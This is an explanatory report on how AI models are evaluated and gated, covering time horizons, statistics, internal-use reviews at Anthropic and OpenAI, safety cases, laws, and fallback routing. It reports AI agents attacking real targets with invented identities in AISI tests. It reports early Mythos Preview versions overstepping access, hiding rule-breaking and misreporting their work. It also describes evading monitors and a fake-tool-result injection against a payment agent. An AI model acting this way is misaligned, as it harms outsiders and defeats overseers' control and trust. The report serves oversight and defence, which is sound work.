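Here *t* is the time a person needs for the task, *h* and *β* are numbers fitted for each model, and σ is a function that converts any number into a probability, with zero converted to 50%. When *t* equals *h*, the model succeeds half the time, so *h* is its *50% time horizon*. Its *80% time horizon* is the shorter task length at which the same curve gives an 80% chance of success. Both measure the difficulty of the tasks the model can manage, not how long it can work alone.

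Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. METR's figures from August 2025, relayed by tdo (2025) in *tdko's Shortform*, put GPT-5's horizons at 2 hours 17 minutes for 50% and 25 minutes for 80%. The older o3 had horizons of 1 hour 32 minutes and 20 minutes. These figures are now out of date. By May 2026 METR was warning that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, and in November Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported that the abilities most relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure.

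Even an 80% success rate is a low standard for unattended work. If GPT-5's curve kept the same shape, its horizon would be just under four minutes at 95% and about half a minute at 99%. METR doesn't publish horizons at these levels. Measuring them would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could change the result. But for dangerous capabilities, even the 50% horizon may be too strict a test, because an attacker can use a model that succeeds one time in five.

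Time horizons also have wide intervals. In January, METR (2026) estimated the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 320 minutes, with an interval from 170 to 729. A model reaches one of the risk levels in METR's example framework when it can complete, with 50% reliability, machine-learning projects that take experts eight hours (480 minutes). The tasks in METR's suite are not the same as those projects, but if they were, the estimate for Opus 4.5 would be well below the threshold, and the model could still have crossed it because the interval extends past 480 minutes.

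A confidence interval covers chance variation in the choice of tasks and in the runs, but not every mistake in the method. When METR expanded its suite from 170 to 228 tasks and revised some of the old ones, its estimate of GPT-5's time horizon rose from 138 minutes to 214. Only 5 of the 31 longest tasks had measured human times, and the rest had estimates. The result also depends on how testers count cheating, which left METR's time horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol in dispute.

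### When results come in clusters

All these formulas treat each task as a separate piece of evidence. Suppose the shop creates 50 tasks by writing ten versions of each of five refund messages. An agent that misunderstands one version will probably misunderstand most of the others. Statisticians estimate the effective number of tasks as *n*/(1 + (*m* − 1)*r*), where *n* is the total number of tasks, *m* is the size of each cluster and *r* is the correlation between results in the same cluster. With clusters of ten and a correlation of 0.5, the 50 tasks provide about as much evidence as nine independent ones.

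In a much larger study, a few sessions, each one participant's attempt, produced most of the failures. *APort Vault* (Uchibeke, 2026) replayed 4,371 attacks on 14 models in a simulated bank. The attacks came from people who competed for prizes between March and August 2026 by trying to talk a payment agent into sending money where it shouldn't. At the three levels where the bank's policy allowed some recipients and forbade others, the models made forbidden payments in 140 of 76,842 evaluations. These 140 came from only 24 of 790 sessions. One session supplied 67 of them (47.9%), and ten sessions supplied 90%.

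Attackers who find a trick that works tend to repeat it. In eight of the sessions, participants pasted in a fake result from the tool that verifies recipients, so the model treated the check as already done. When the models received the attackers' full sequence of messages, this trick accounted for 111 of the 113 forbidden payments at one level. Counting each payment separately would greatly overstate how many ways participants had found to defeat the agent.

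Uchibeke also ran the attacks with a program that checked each payment against the policy before executing it. With this check, no forbidden payments occurred in 69,297 evaluations. If every evaluation is treated as independent, the rare-failure bound is 0.0043% per evaluation. If only sessions are treated as independent, it is 3/790, or 0.38% per session. Uchibeke quotes the session figure because it is more cautious, even though his company developed the check. Five of the models made no forbidden payments even without the check, but each faced at most the same 790 sessions, so their thousands of clean evaluations don't support a tighter bound either.

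The usual remedy is to calculate the interval from whole clusters. Kwa and colleagues randomly drew families of similar tasks, then tasks within those families, then runs within those tasks, and recalculated the horizons. They repeated this 10,000 times and took the interval from the spread of the results. Their models all attempted the same tasks, so an unusually easy selection would raise every model's horizon. This made them more confident in the trend than in the figure for any one model. A gate that compares a new model with an earlier one on the same tasks has the same advantage, because some of the luck in the choice of tasks cancels out.

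### Many checkpoints and a safety margin

Developers save many versions of a model, called checkpoints, during training. If they test each one and keep the first that passes, they are more likely to get a pass by luck. An agent with a true success rate of 75% has about a 9% chance of scoring at least 42 out of 50. If ten checkpoints all have that true rate and each gets a fresh set of tasks, there is about a 62% chance that at least one reaches 42. Reusing the same tasks creates a different problem, because the developer may gradually adjust the model to suit them. A developer can avoid both problems by choosing the checkpoint first and then testing it once on tasks nobody has used before.

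Repeated tests are still necessary for dangerous capabilities, because results from an early checkpoint don't show what a later one can do. METR's example framework suggests light testing each time effective computing power doubles, after each stage of further training, and before the model gets new tools. Each test can raise a false alarm, but a developer who retests after every alarm until a result looks safe will eventually get one that does. All the results should therefore count, including the alarms.

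Developers sometimes release a slightly different version of a model from the one they tested. According to the Frontier Model Forum, some developers are exploring ways to test a nearby checkpoint and use automatic measurements to confirm that the final model hasn't changed much. The Forum says these methods are not yet reliable, so developers make conservative assumptions about how much capabilities may have changed.

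A *safety margin* is the gap a developer leaves between a test result and the level it considers dangerous. In METR's example framework, the margin has to cover weak elicitation, improvements after the test, and the chance that someone gets round the safeguards. A confidence interval doesn't account for any of these. Suppose a model would be dangerous if it could complete 40% of a set of attack tasks, and it completes 12 out of 50, or 24%. The upper end of the confidence interval is about 37%, so the model seems to be below the dangerous level. But if users could add ten percentage points within a few months through better prompts and tools, the model could reach 47%. The Forum suggests leaving room for such gains or giving the result an expiry date.

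The size of the margin is much harder to justify than the interval. Developers can look at the gains earlier models made from better prompting, but the next model may respond differently. A large margin also makes the gate stricter than its published threshold suggests, so a developer should state the margin and the threshold separately.

### Ten runs out of 122

AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs in which seven models tried to solve cybersecurity challenges on simulated networks. In 10 of the runs, an agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations on the internet. AISI counted 19 such actions. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented people to vouch for it. A human maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

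Ten of 122 runs is 8.2%, with a Wilson interval from about 4.5% to 14.4%. But this average doesn't describe any of the models. Anthropic's Mythos 5 acted this way in nine of its 43 runs, a rate of 21%, with an interval from about 11% to 35%. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in one of its 35 runs, which gives an interval from about 0.5% to 14.5%. The other five models never did so in a combined 44 runs, which still allows a combined rate of up to 6.6%.

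Even these intervals are probably too narrow, because the runs were not independent. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate, with instructions for using accounts it had created, and later agents found and used them. Most of the 19 actions came from one sustained effort by a single agent.

The conditions were also unusual. AISI had deliberately given the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' classifiers for cyber misuse. It had not told the agents to leave real people alone. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe it had to go outside the intended scope to solve the task, but agents also misbehaved when their instructions were correct. The programmer Willison (2026) was not at all surprised by the attacks on real targets, given the open internet and the missing classifiers. AISI itself says it can't yet tell how likely such behaviour is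 elsewhere. More runs would give a more precise rate for this setup, but a business could not infer from them how often the public version of Mythos 5 would behave this way.

For some decisions, the failure rate hardly matters. If a laboratory forbids agents with open internet access from ever attacking outsiders, one confirmed attack shows that it can't rely on the model to obey. AISI responded by restricting internet access in its cyber tests and adding monitoring that can block an action during a run.

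### What a wrong decision costs

A shop can calculate its threshold from what a wrong decision costs. Suppose a clerk costs the shop $2 for each refund request, and a wrong decision by the agent costs $40 on average. The agent saves money if it is wrong on fewer than 5% of requests, which gives the first shop's threshold of 95%. If a wrong decision costs only $10, the threshold falls to 80%, as at the second shop.

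Costs also determine how sure the shop should be before it lets the agent through. If *q* is the probability that the agent is not good enough, letting it through makes sense when

*q* < cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a false pass).

A false alarm means rejecting an agent that is good enough, and a false pass means accepting one that isn't. Suppose the second shop considered every success rate equally likely before testing its agent. After 42 successes in 50 tasks, there is still a 28% chance that the true rate is below 80%. If a false pass is twice as bad as a false alarm, the highest acceptable chance is 33%, so the agent passes. If a false pass is ten times as bad, the highest acceptable chance is 9%, so the agent fails with the same score.

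Wrongly clearing a model with dangerous capabilities is far worse than a false alarm, so developers may choose to send too many models for further testing, as the Frontier Model Forum notes. A reliability gate should require the *lower* end of the interval to be above the threshold, and a dangerous-capability gate should require the *upper* end to be below it. If the interval includes the threshold, developers should either test more or apply the safeguards without waiting for proof, as OpenAI decided to do with GPT-5.3-Codex.

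Requiring safeguards until a test shows that a model is below the threshold also gives developers a reason to test properly. If a test is too small to show this, the developer has to pay for more tasks or accept the safeguards. If safeguards applied only once a test had proved that the model was dangerous, a developer would benefit from running a test too small to prove anything. Most of the people whom a dangerous model could harm have no part in the decision, so a developer that counts only its own losses will set the threshold too high.

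## What must a model pass before the developer uses it internally?

Anthropic's staff used Claude Mythos Preview for six weeks before the company announced it on April 7, 2026. A rule that required a model to pass evaluations only before release would not have covered that internal use.

A new model also does different work inside the company than it will later do for customers. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) describes staff using Mythos Preview in research, training, security and safeguards, sometimes without frequent human involvement. The model could handle many tasks that would take a specialist hours or days. It wasn't permitted to manage access controls, but it had the opportunity to do most of the harmful things that worried Anthropic. The company therefore couldn't argue that a lack of means to do damage made the model safe.

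The update covers six ways a model could cause harm. It could do deliberately weak work across safety research in general, or sabotage particular projects. It could hide weaknesses in code for later models to exploit, or corrupt its successors' training data. It could copy its weights out of the company, or keep an unauthorised copy of itself running inside the company. The first four would mainly make future models more dangerous, and withholding the model from customers would not undo them. The model might already have damaged the safety research that the next release gate relies on by the time its own gate applied.

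Misuse by outsiders matters less at this stage because only staff have access. The update covers what the model might do against its developer's wishes, and leaves out intentional misuse and honest mistakes. The evidence for internal use therefore comes mostly from alignment evaluations.

### Anthropic's 24-hour review

Anthropic let its staff use new versions of earlier models, including as agents on the company's code, as soon as tests during training suggested that they were ready. Mythos Preview was improving so much during training that Anthropic added a separate review for the first time. For 24 hours, only a small group could test the first usable version, and nobody could use it for ordinary work in agentic tools such as Claude Code, the company's coding agent.

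A team from alignment, interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model) and security ran about a dozen sets of tests at the same time, some of them on what the model would choose to do. The team ran an automated audit, in which another AI system looks for bad behaviour, and tested a version of the model with its awareness of being tested suppressed. They replayed a week of real requests staff had sent to coding agents and reviewed the model's recent behaviour in training. Security specialists tried to get it to steal its own weights or the company's root cryptographic keys.

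The team also tested whether the model could evade safeguards, whether it was deliberately doing badly on dangerous-capability tests, and how well it could reason without writing anything down. If a model can hide what it is doing, a clean result on the first group of tests is less convincing.

The team found no evidence that the model had coherent goals of its own that conflicted with Anthropic's, and recommended going ahead. Even under pressure, the model refused to help steal weights or keys. When it received malicious instructions in one test, it told the user instead of following them. Research leaders reviewed the recommendation and lifted the block, and internal use began on February 24.

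Some findings were less reassuring. The model was better than its predecessor at completing a secret side task without a monitor noticing, and much better at reasoning without leaving a written trace. It also tended to misrepresent its work, for example by claiming to have carried out steps it hadn't or by knowingly submitting incorrect proofs. The team could still detect this in transcripts, though the model's competence made that harder. Anthropic describes the review as a coarse check for the most acute risks and does not mention any score that would have blocked internal use.

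### What only later use revealed

The most concerning behaviour appeared after the review. Anthropic recorded a few dozen significant incidents in internal use, nearly all with early versions of the model. When a researcher asked one version to stop a single evaluation job, it stopped all similar jobs, including other people's, despite specific warnings to be careful. Another version posted internal technical material on a public web page. Early versions also searched the memory of running programs for passwords and similar credentials, and in several cases reached resources that Anthropic had deliberately withheld. One version found a way to edit files without permission and then kept the edits out of the change history.

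Anthropic thinks these versions were trying to finish their assigned tasks, though in ways nobody wanted, and had no hidden aim. If so, the review's main conclusion was correct but too narrow, because a model without hostile goals can still do serious damage when it treats a restriction as an obstacle to finishing the job.

Anthropic gives several reasons why the review missed this behaviour. It tended to occur in long sessions on computers with network access, which are hard for Anthropic's automated auditor to imitate. It was also rare. The model tried to get round restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of outputs, and broke a rule and then tried to hide it in fewer than 0.001% of interactions. Testers would need about 300,000 independent interactions to have a 95% chance of seeing a behaviour that occurs once in 100,000, and they would also have to recognise it.

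The time limit encouraged the team to look for the most blatant failures, and nobody had rehearsed the tests on an earlier version to find technical problems. The review was also meant to keep the model away from most staff, and even with more time, a small group can't produce the variety of work that a whole company does.

Replaying old requests only partly solves this problem, because those requests came from people working with a weaker model. Once staff had Mythos Preview, they often gave it more access and checked on it less, because it was more reliable. A replay can't include jobs that nobody had yet trusted a model to do.

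In a sample of several hundred thousand training transcripts, Anthropic's monitoring tool flagged the model for expanding its own access in about 0.2% of episodes. The model tried to get round network restrictions in about 0.05% of episodes and succeeded in about 0.01%. Anthropic says that its monitoring had raised some concern, but that it was unclear whether this behaviour would carry over to real work. It admits that it did not know how risky the early versions were when it first let staff use them.

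This is a reason to decide beforehand which findings from training should restrict internal use. The review team had access to recent training behaviour, but reviewers who are mainly asking whether a model is plotting something can easily discount a record of rare and mostly harmless shortcuts. The developer could have set a rule, for example, that a model which breaks out of network restrictions in training may not work on networked computers until someone has tested it there at length. Such a rule would have delayed useful work, possibly for nothing, but the decision would not have depended on how worried people felt that day.

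Anthropic plans to repeat the review for future models, with rehearsals and more tests inside the tools that staff use. It also changed the model's training several times in response to the incidents, and it saw no equally severe behaviour from the final version. Internal use was therefore both a risk and the best test of the model. A company can get much of the same evidence at lower risk by widening access in steps, starting with work that it can easily undo.

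### How Anthropic argued that the risk was low

The risk update came out six weeks after internal use began, so it could draw on the incidents. In it, Anthropic estimates how likely the model is to attempt one of the six routes to harm, and how likely an attempt would be to succeed despite monitoring and security. If the chance of an attempt were 1% and the chance of success 10%, the risk would be 0.1%. Anthropic states the result in words, rating the risk as very low but higher than before.

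Part of the first estimate rests on experience with earlier models. Anthropic believes that models up to Claude Opus 4.6 could not have reliably hidden dangerous goals during their heavy use, so the absence of warning signs suggests that they had no such goals. It developed Mythos Preview in a broadly similar way, so it expects a similar result. Anthropic gives this argument less weight than before because Mythos Preview's abilities increased more over its predecessor's than in earlier releases. The argument is weakest for the models that most need a gate, because they differ most from their predecessors.

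The risk of internal use depends as much on how staff use the model as on the model itself. Anthropic considers serious harm more likely when a model does a senior engineer's work with very little oversight than when people closely review its work. Mythos Preview was moving towards the less supervised kind of use during those six weeks. An approval for internal use should therefore specify the kind of work and the amount of checking it is based on, and it should lapse when staff start to check less.

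Anthropic also found errors in its own training, monitoring, evaluation and security during the model's development. A process for finding training tasks that reward cheating caught many of them, but not all in time. The company doesn't think the errors were dangerous at this level of capability, but says they show "a standard of rigor that would be insufficient for more capable future models". That sets a higher standard for the next model, though only people inside the company can see whether Anthropic meets it. The public version of the report has redactions. Anthropic's technical staff can read the full text, and the company planned to give it to some outside reviewers.

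### OpenAI's pause and its three stages

OpenAI adopted internal gates after its own agents had caused incidents. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributes the company's August slowdown in development to the Hugging Face incident and early evidence that GPT-6 Astra might be Critical in cybersecurity. In September, an internal research model exploited a misconfiguration to get limited internet access, and the company halted training and evaluation of its most capable models. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* reports that training and internal use of these models resumed on October 1, after OpenAI had added safeguards and barred internet access during frontier training.

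The evidence that allowed OpenAI to restart training was more about its computers than its models. OpenAI could show that it had closed a route to the internet without showing that any model had become less inclined to use one. This is a reasonable basis for resuming training, where the company can restrict what a model reaches, but a weaker one for internal use, where the model needs access to do its job. The evidence about the computers was also incomplete. NDTV reports that METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system.

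OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) sets out three stages, research, internal deployment and external deployment, and requires a safety review before a model moves from one to the next. At each stage, OpenAI judges whether its protections together are sufficient for what the model can do and what it can access. The stages apply more widely than the rule in OpenAI's older Preparedness Framework that a Critical rating triggers safeguards during development.

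In the research stage, OpenAI assumes that it can't yet fully rely on the model's alignment, so the evidence has to show that containment works. Teams of OpenAI's strongest models try to reach the internet, escape their boundaries or contact agents they should be isolated from. A model that held back would make containment look stronger than it is, so OpenAI also needs reason to believe that the models tried their best.

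Before deploying a model internally, a developer needs stronger evidence about how it behaves, because staff will give it practical work and wider access. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes some of this evidence. During training, the company tracks how often its monitoring flags misaligned behaviour and uses the results to help decide whether to continue or change a run. It also runs fixed tests of whether a model bypasses explicit refusals, hides obstacles from users, takes destructive actions, exceeds its permissions or carries out unauthorised requests from other agents.

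OpenAI is still working to extend these tests to realistic research work and longer interactions, the area where Anthropic's 24-hour review fell short. If the tests don't yet cover the work that a model will do for researchers, reviewers deciding on internal deployment have to infer its behaviour from shorter or more artificial tasks. OpenAI partly makes up for this by monitoring every internal deployment that uses tools, which can reveal a failure soon after it begins but can't provide evidence for the decision to deploy.

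It is also unclear who must agree to each step. OpenAI says its Safety Advisory Group "may" review these decisions, with oversight from a board committee. A rule naming the decisions the group must review would be easier to enforce and would not require a single test score.

### Safety cases for training

On September 28, during the pause, OpenAI proposed a gate that would apply even earlier. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that a developer should have to produce structured safety documentation before it continues any frontier *reinforcement-learning* run, in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for good results. Ideally, the documentation would be a safety case like those Google prepares for some releases. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) points out that safety-critical industries used such cases long before AI developers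 did.

A safety case differs from a set of test results because the developer has to state what the results are supposed to prove. Suppose Anthropic had written one before giving its staff Mythos Preview. The main claim might have been that the model could work on internal code without causing serious harm. One supporting claim would have been that it behaves acceptably in sessions lasting many hours, but most of the tests cited as evidence would have been much shorter. A reviewer could have seen this gap and asked for longer tests or restricted the length of sessions. The gap was much easier to overlook when reading the dozen sets of results one by one.

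Before these incidents, *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) argued that developers should be able to explain why their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy. It defined development to include training and fine-tuning, and deployment to include using a system for certain real-world tasks. Under these definitions, a developer would need one argument for continuing a training run and another for letting its engineers use the resulting model.

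Writing a safety case for training is harder than writing one for an aircraft. An aircraft keeps the design that engineers assessed, but training changes the model and is meant to make it more capable. A case written at the start has to cover a model that doesn't exist yet, so it would need conditions, such as stopping the run if the model starts to evade monitoring or gains an ability that the case assumed it lacked. OpenAI acknowledges that new behaviour can emerge at each level of capability, and treats the rigour of aviation and nuclear power as something to work towards.

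Its first guidelines cover technical safeguards, operational practices and the investigation of misalignment incidents. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thezvi was unsure whether these guidelines would be enough but thought that, if fully implemented, they would be "miles ahead" of current practice. By November, OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases and required stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training. Outsiders would need to read one of these safety cases to know whether it makes an argument that someone could challenge or mainly records that staff completed a checklist.

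### Anthropic's 14-day wait

Anthropic's newest rule sets a waiting period for one internal use of a model, whereas the gates above all concern whether a model is safe to use. For the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, the company will not use it for "research aimed at improving the capabilities of future AI models", according to Amodei's essay, as quoted in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026). The aim is to slow *recursive self-improvement*, in which each model helps to build a better one, before people lose the ability to follow or control the process.

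The wording allows safety research, security work and ordinary business tasks from the first day. This exemption is sensible because defenders should have the best tools early, and a total ban would prevent the internal testing that a new model needs. But it requires someone to sort research by purpose. A tool that finds faults in training code could make the next model safer, more capable or both, and the researcher who wants to use the new model will often be the person who describes the project.

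A waiting period also differs from an evaluation gate because it ends on a fixed date whatever the tests show. The checkpoints Amodei has suggested are closer to a gate. According to NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?*, once a model became capable enough, its developer would have to show that it was safe in particular ways before developing it further or deploying it. Staff could use the 14 days to gather such evidence, but the pledge doesn't require that evidence for research use.

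The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that Amodei recommended a wait of 60 to 90 days in the same essay. He said that Anthropic may lengthen its own wait over time, and that even a short wait stops a new model from immediately starting work on the next generation. Häggström, who wants development to stop, found the offer grossly inadequate. He had earlier compared Amodei's proposals to slowing a car from 90 to 50 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and now thought that slowing to 85 would have been more accurate. He assumes, optimistically in his own view, that there would be six more generations of Claude between the start of rapid self-improvement and a critical level of capability, in which case 14-day waits would add up to 84 days.

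The actual delay to research could be much shorter than the wait, because researchers can keep using the previous model. Suppose they work at 1.8 times their normal speed with the previous model and would work at twice their normal speed with the new one. In a 14-day wait, they would complete 25.2 days of normal work instead of 28, and they could make up the difference in 1.4 days with the new model. Even a 90-day wait would set them back by only nine days.

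A fixed wait would slow development much more if models became able to build their successors quickly and without much human help. If only the newest model could do this, and it took three days, a 14-day wait would stretch each generation from three days to 17. The wait therefore has little effect at the current pace but a large one in the situation that Amodei most wants to prevent. This is the best argument for adopting it now, while it causes little delay. It also means that Anthropic's commitment would be tested later, when keeping the rule would cause long delays.

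Anthropic also postponed *pretraining* (the first and longest stage of training) for its next model by six weeks, and will extend the delay beyond January if it is not satisfied with its safety and security by then. This condition makes the delay more like a gate than the 14-day wait is, although Anthropic decides whether the condition has been met. The Straits Times also reports that the company used the time to find and fix over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, and that it pushed back the full internal deployment of a frontier model. The number of issues shows that staff did the work, but we can't infer much about the danger from it without knowing how serious the issues were.

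### Can outsiders check the delays?

An outsider would need to know when training ended and what staff did with the model afterwards to verify the 14-day wait, and neither can be learned from the release date. Even with this information, it is unclear when the wait starts, because developers use early versions while training continues. Anthropic's staff began using a version of Mythos Preview in February, and the company kept changing the model's training after that. If staff used such a version for capability research, the pledge's wording would not make clear whether the 14 days had begun.

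Embedded evaluators could check the records if they had access to them, but researchers quoted in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) said that OpenAI's equivalent programme gives its assessors only narrow access. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi similarly thinks that both companies, to protect trade secrets, have not given evaluators the employee-like access they promised.

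In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argued that progress had to slow so that work on preventing risks could keep up. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes laws that would require risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on self-improvement, and a slower pace of frontier development. It presents Anthropic's own voluntary measures as first steps that the company hopes to formalise. Amodei opposes a full pause because he thinks that authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first, that AI offers great benefits, and that it can be built safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely.

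thezvi accepts much of the case for legislation but sees no explanation of why Amodei believes that Anthropic can build AI safely, or how the company would notice if it couldn't. That objection applies to the internal gates as well. The 24-hour review found that the model was safe enough to use, and the company learned of its most serious problems by using it. Anthropic did notice, and published what it found, which counts in its favour. But the incidents were mostly conspicuous, and a model that was better at concealment would have left less to notice.

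Outsiders currently can't check whether Anthropic keeps its promise to wait 14 days. An independent evaluator could check, without the research becoming public, if Anthropic shared a log of which models staff used for which projects. Anthropic would also need to define when training ends and say who decides whether a project counts as capability research.

### Legal duties

California, New York and the European Union have rules relevant to internal use, but none sets a test that a model must pass first.

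California's SB 53 addresses internal use most explicitly. It requires each large frontier developer to publish a framework explaining how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets round human oversight. A catastrophic risk is one involving more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The framework must also cover how the developer reviews its risk assessments when deciding to use a model extensively inside the company. Developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of their assessments of internal-use risk every three months or on another reasonable schedule.

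This gives the state some information, but it may arrive late. Mythos Preview went from wide internal use to its announcement in six weeks, so a quarterly summary could reach the state after that period had ended. The public learns even less, because the law doesn't require a developer to publish a report on a new model until it offers the model to others.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, follows California's law in most respects and also relies on a framework that the developer writes. It gives developers 72 hours to report a serious safety incident, while California generally allows 15 days. Faster reports could matter for internal use, because an agent that escapes a company's systems may affect other people long before the model is released.

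Companies can voluntarily sign the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the AI Act. Those that sign commit to assessing and reducing severe risks throughout a model's life, including during development, and to giving regulators a full report by the time they put the model on the market. A recital to the Act suggests that a model does not count as on the market if the company uses it only for internal processes that are not essential to a product or service and don't affect people's rights. A developer that kept a powerful model for its own research might therefore argue that its main duties had not yet begun.

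Companies also have room to interpret these rules. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote for the California and EU rules, applies to models the company has deployed externally. It covers internal models only "in some cases", for risks that arise when a model circumvents oversight. California's SB 53 names that risk, but only as one example of catastrophic risk from internal use. A model that helped an employee steal dangerous information would also pose a risk from internal use, even if it did not circumvent oversight.

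Anthropic wrote a separate compliance framework for SB 53 alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy, and thezvi takes this as a sign that a company can publish one document to comply with the law and follow another. The separation could be innocent, since a legal document has to be stable and a company may want to promise more elsewhere. But SB 53 requires developers to follow the framework they publish under it, so a promise made only in an essay, such as the 14-day wait, is not legally binding in the same way.

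States can also act after an incident. In November, California sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general described the Hugging Face incident as one of 80 that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. A lawsuit may make companies more careful with later models, but it does not decide whether staff can start using the current one. Lawmakers could influence that decision more directly by requiring developers to finish a written assessment before wide internal use and to notify the state on the day it begins. Neither requirement would make officials choose a benchmark or a passing score.

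## How do evaluations decide which model handles a request?

Once a model is on sale, its developer can still route particular requests to a different model, as Anthropic does when Fable 5's classifiers pass a flagged request to Claude Opus 4.8. For a developer worried about misuse, a high score in a dangerous field is a reason to keep the stronger model away from a request. Customers also route requests between models, but they weigh quality against cost, so they treat a high score as a reason to pay for the stronger model.

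### One request to GPT-5.3-Codex

Suppose a programmer asks GPT-5.3-Codex to write code that exploits a known flaw in her company's website, to check that a repair worked. Because OpenAI treats the model as High in cybersecurity, her request has to pass two checks, described in the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026). A fast *topic classifier* identifies whether the request concerns cybersecurity. If it does, a slower *reasoning monitor* assesses what the request would help someone do. The same checks cover the model's answers.

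The monitor uses three main categories. Low-risk work is legitimate or educational but might help an attacker. High-risk work includes complex exploits and large-scale scanning, which both attackers and defenders do. Harmful actions include stealing passwords or damaging someone else's system. OpenAI forbids harmful actions and restricts high-risk work. The programmer's request is probably high-risk.

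According to OpenAI's developer guide *Cyber Safety*, high-risk requests go to GPT-5.2, an older model that is less capable in cybersecurity. Developers can see in their request logs which model answered. At launch, a test version of Codex's command-line tool also displayed a notice, and OpenAI promised to add the notice to the other versions within days. Until then, some users could get weaker answers without an obvious explanation.

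OpenAI initially applied many of these checks to whole accounts, so a flagged programmer could lose access to the newer model for other work too. She could report a mistaken flag, or regain access by verifying her identity. OpenAI said it planned to check individual requests instead in most cases.

This arrangement reduces risk only if the fallback model is worse at the dangerous work, and the evidence for that was mixed. In OpenAI's card, GPT-5.3-Codex completed 10 of 11 simulated network attacks and the reasoning version of GPT-5.2 completed seven. But Irregular, an outside security laboratory, found that GPT-5.2 did better on its own network attacks (100% against 86%) and on finding and exploiting vulnerabilities (80% against 72%). Irregular ran the two models in different harnesses, so the differences may not come from the models alone, but the results are still a reason for developers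 to test a fallback model as carefully as the model it replaces.

### Access for verified defenders

The wording of a request often doesn't reveal what someone intends to do with the answer. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) describes a user who asks a model to find vulnerabilities in "my code". The user may want to repair the code or attack a system that runs it. OpenAI therefore also considers who is asking. Individuals can verify their identity, and companies can apply for team-wide access.

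By May OpenAI offered three levels of access, and its *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) shows how responses to the same request differ between them. An ordinary user who asks for a working demonstration of a published flaw gets a warning, or a refusal with an offer of safer help, such as a tool that finds affected software. A verified defender gets the demonstration. If the defender then asks the model to try it on a live website, the model refuses, but GPT-5.5-Cyber, a version for approved specialists, complies. OpenAI trained that version mainly to refuse less, and did not intend it to be much better at hacking.

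An attacker might still pass the identity check, so OpenAI continues to monitor verified accounts. Since June 2026, it has also required individual members who use its most permissive models to have phishing-resistant account security, because an attacker could otherwise get a defender's access by tricking them into revealing their password.

In July OpenAI released the GPT-5.6 models: Sol, the most capable, and the cheaper Terra and Luna. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes classifiers that examine activity inside Sol and Terra while they generate an answer. If the activity suggests a harmful answer, the system pauses the answer and runs another check, then blocks the answer or lets it continue. According to OpenAI's help page, users whose requests need extra checks may get the option to retry on Luna, but the system doesn't switch models unless they choose to.

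OpenAI still considers an account's history as well as each request. After a large number of flagged requests, an account may get extra checks for a time on everything it sends to Sol or Terra, including unrelated work. Luna is a different kind of fallback from GPT-5.2 because OpenAI treats Luna, like Sol and Terra, as High in cybersecurity. A user who retries on Luna gets a weaker model, and the basic monitoring still applies.

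With GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI added a way to adjust the model itself, training it so that it can refuse a wider range of requests from users flagged as high-risk. These users can keep the strongest model for ordinary work, but the protection depends on Astra refusing to use abilities it has, whereas rerouting relies on a fallback model that lacks them. For defenders, OpenAI planned to extend Astra's advanced cybersecurity functions from its first testers to Daybreak Blue, one of two access tiers announced in *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows*.

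### Anthropic's fallback models

At first Opus 4.8 took over from Fable 5 in every field, but Anthropic has since chosen fallback models field by field. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* and Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* describe the arrangement as it stood in autumn 2026:

| Model the user chose | Who answers flagged cybersecurity requests | Who answers flagged biology requests |
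|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 or 5.1 | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 |
| Opus 5.5 | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 |
| Opus 5 | Opus 4.8 | No fallback |

Anthropic judged Opus 5 less capable than Fable 5 at the long biological research tasks that could lead to significant risks. Opus 5 can therefore answer biology questions under safeguards like those on Opus 4.8, and can take over such questions from stronger models. In cybersecurity, higher-risk requests go from Opus 5 to Opus 4.8. A single danger rating for each model would not show this difference between domains. A few requests about building advanced language models go from Opus 5.5 to Opus 5. No model answers requests that try to extract the hidden reasoning of Opus 5 or 5.5.

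In Anthropic's own apps, the switch to the weaker model happens automatically unless the user turns it off. A notice explains the change, a label shows which model answered, and the conversation stays on that model until the user switches back. The classifiers process everything the model does, including files and search results, so text that the user didn't write can trigger a fallback.

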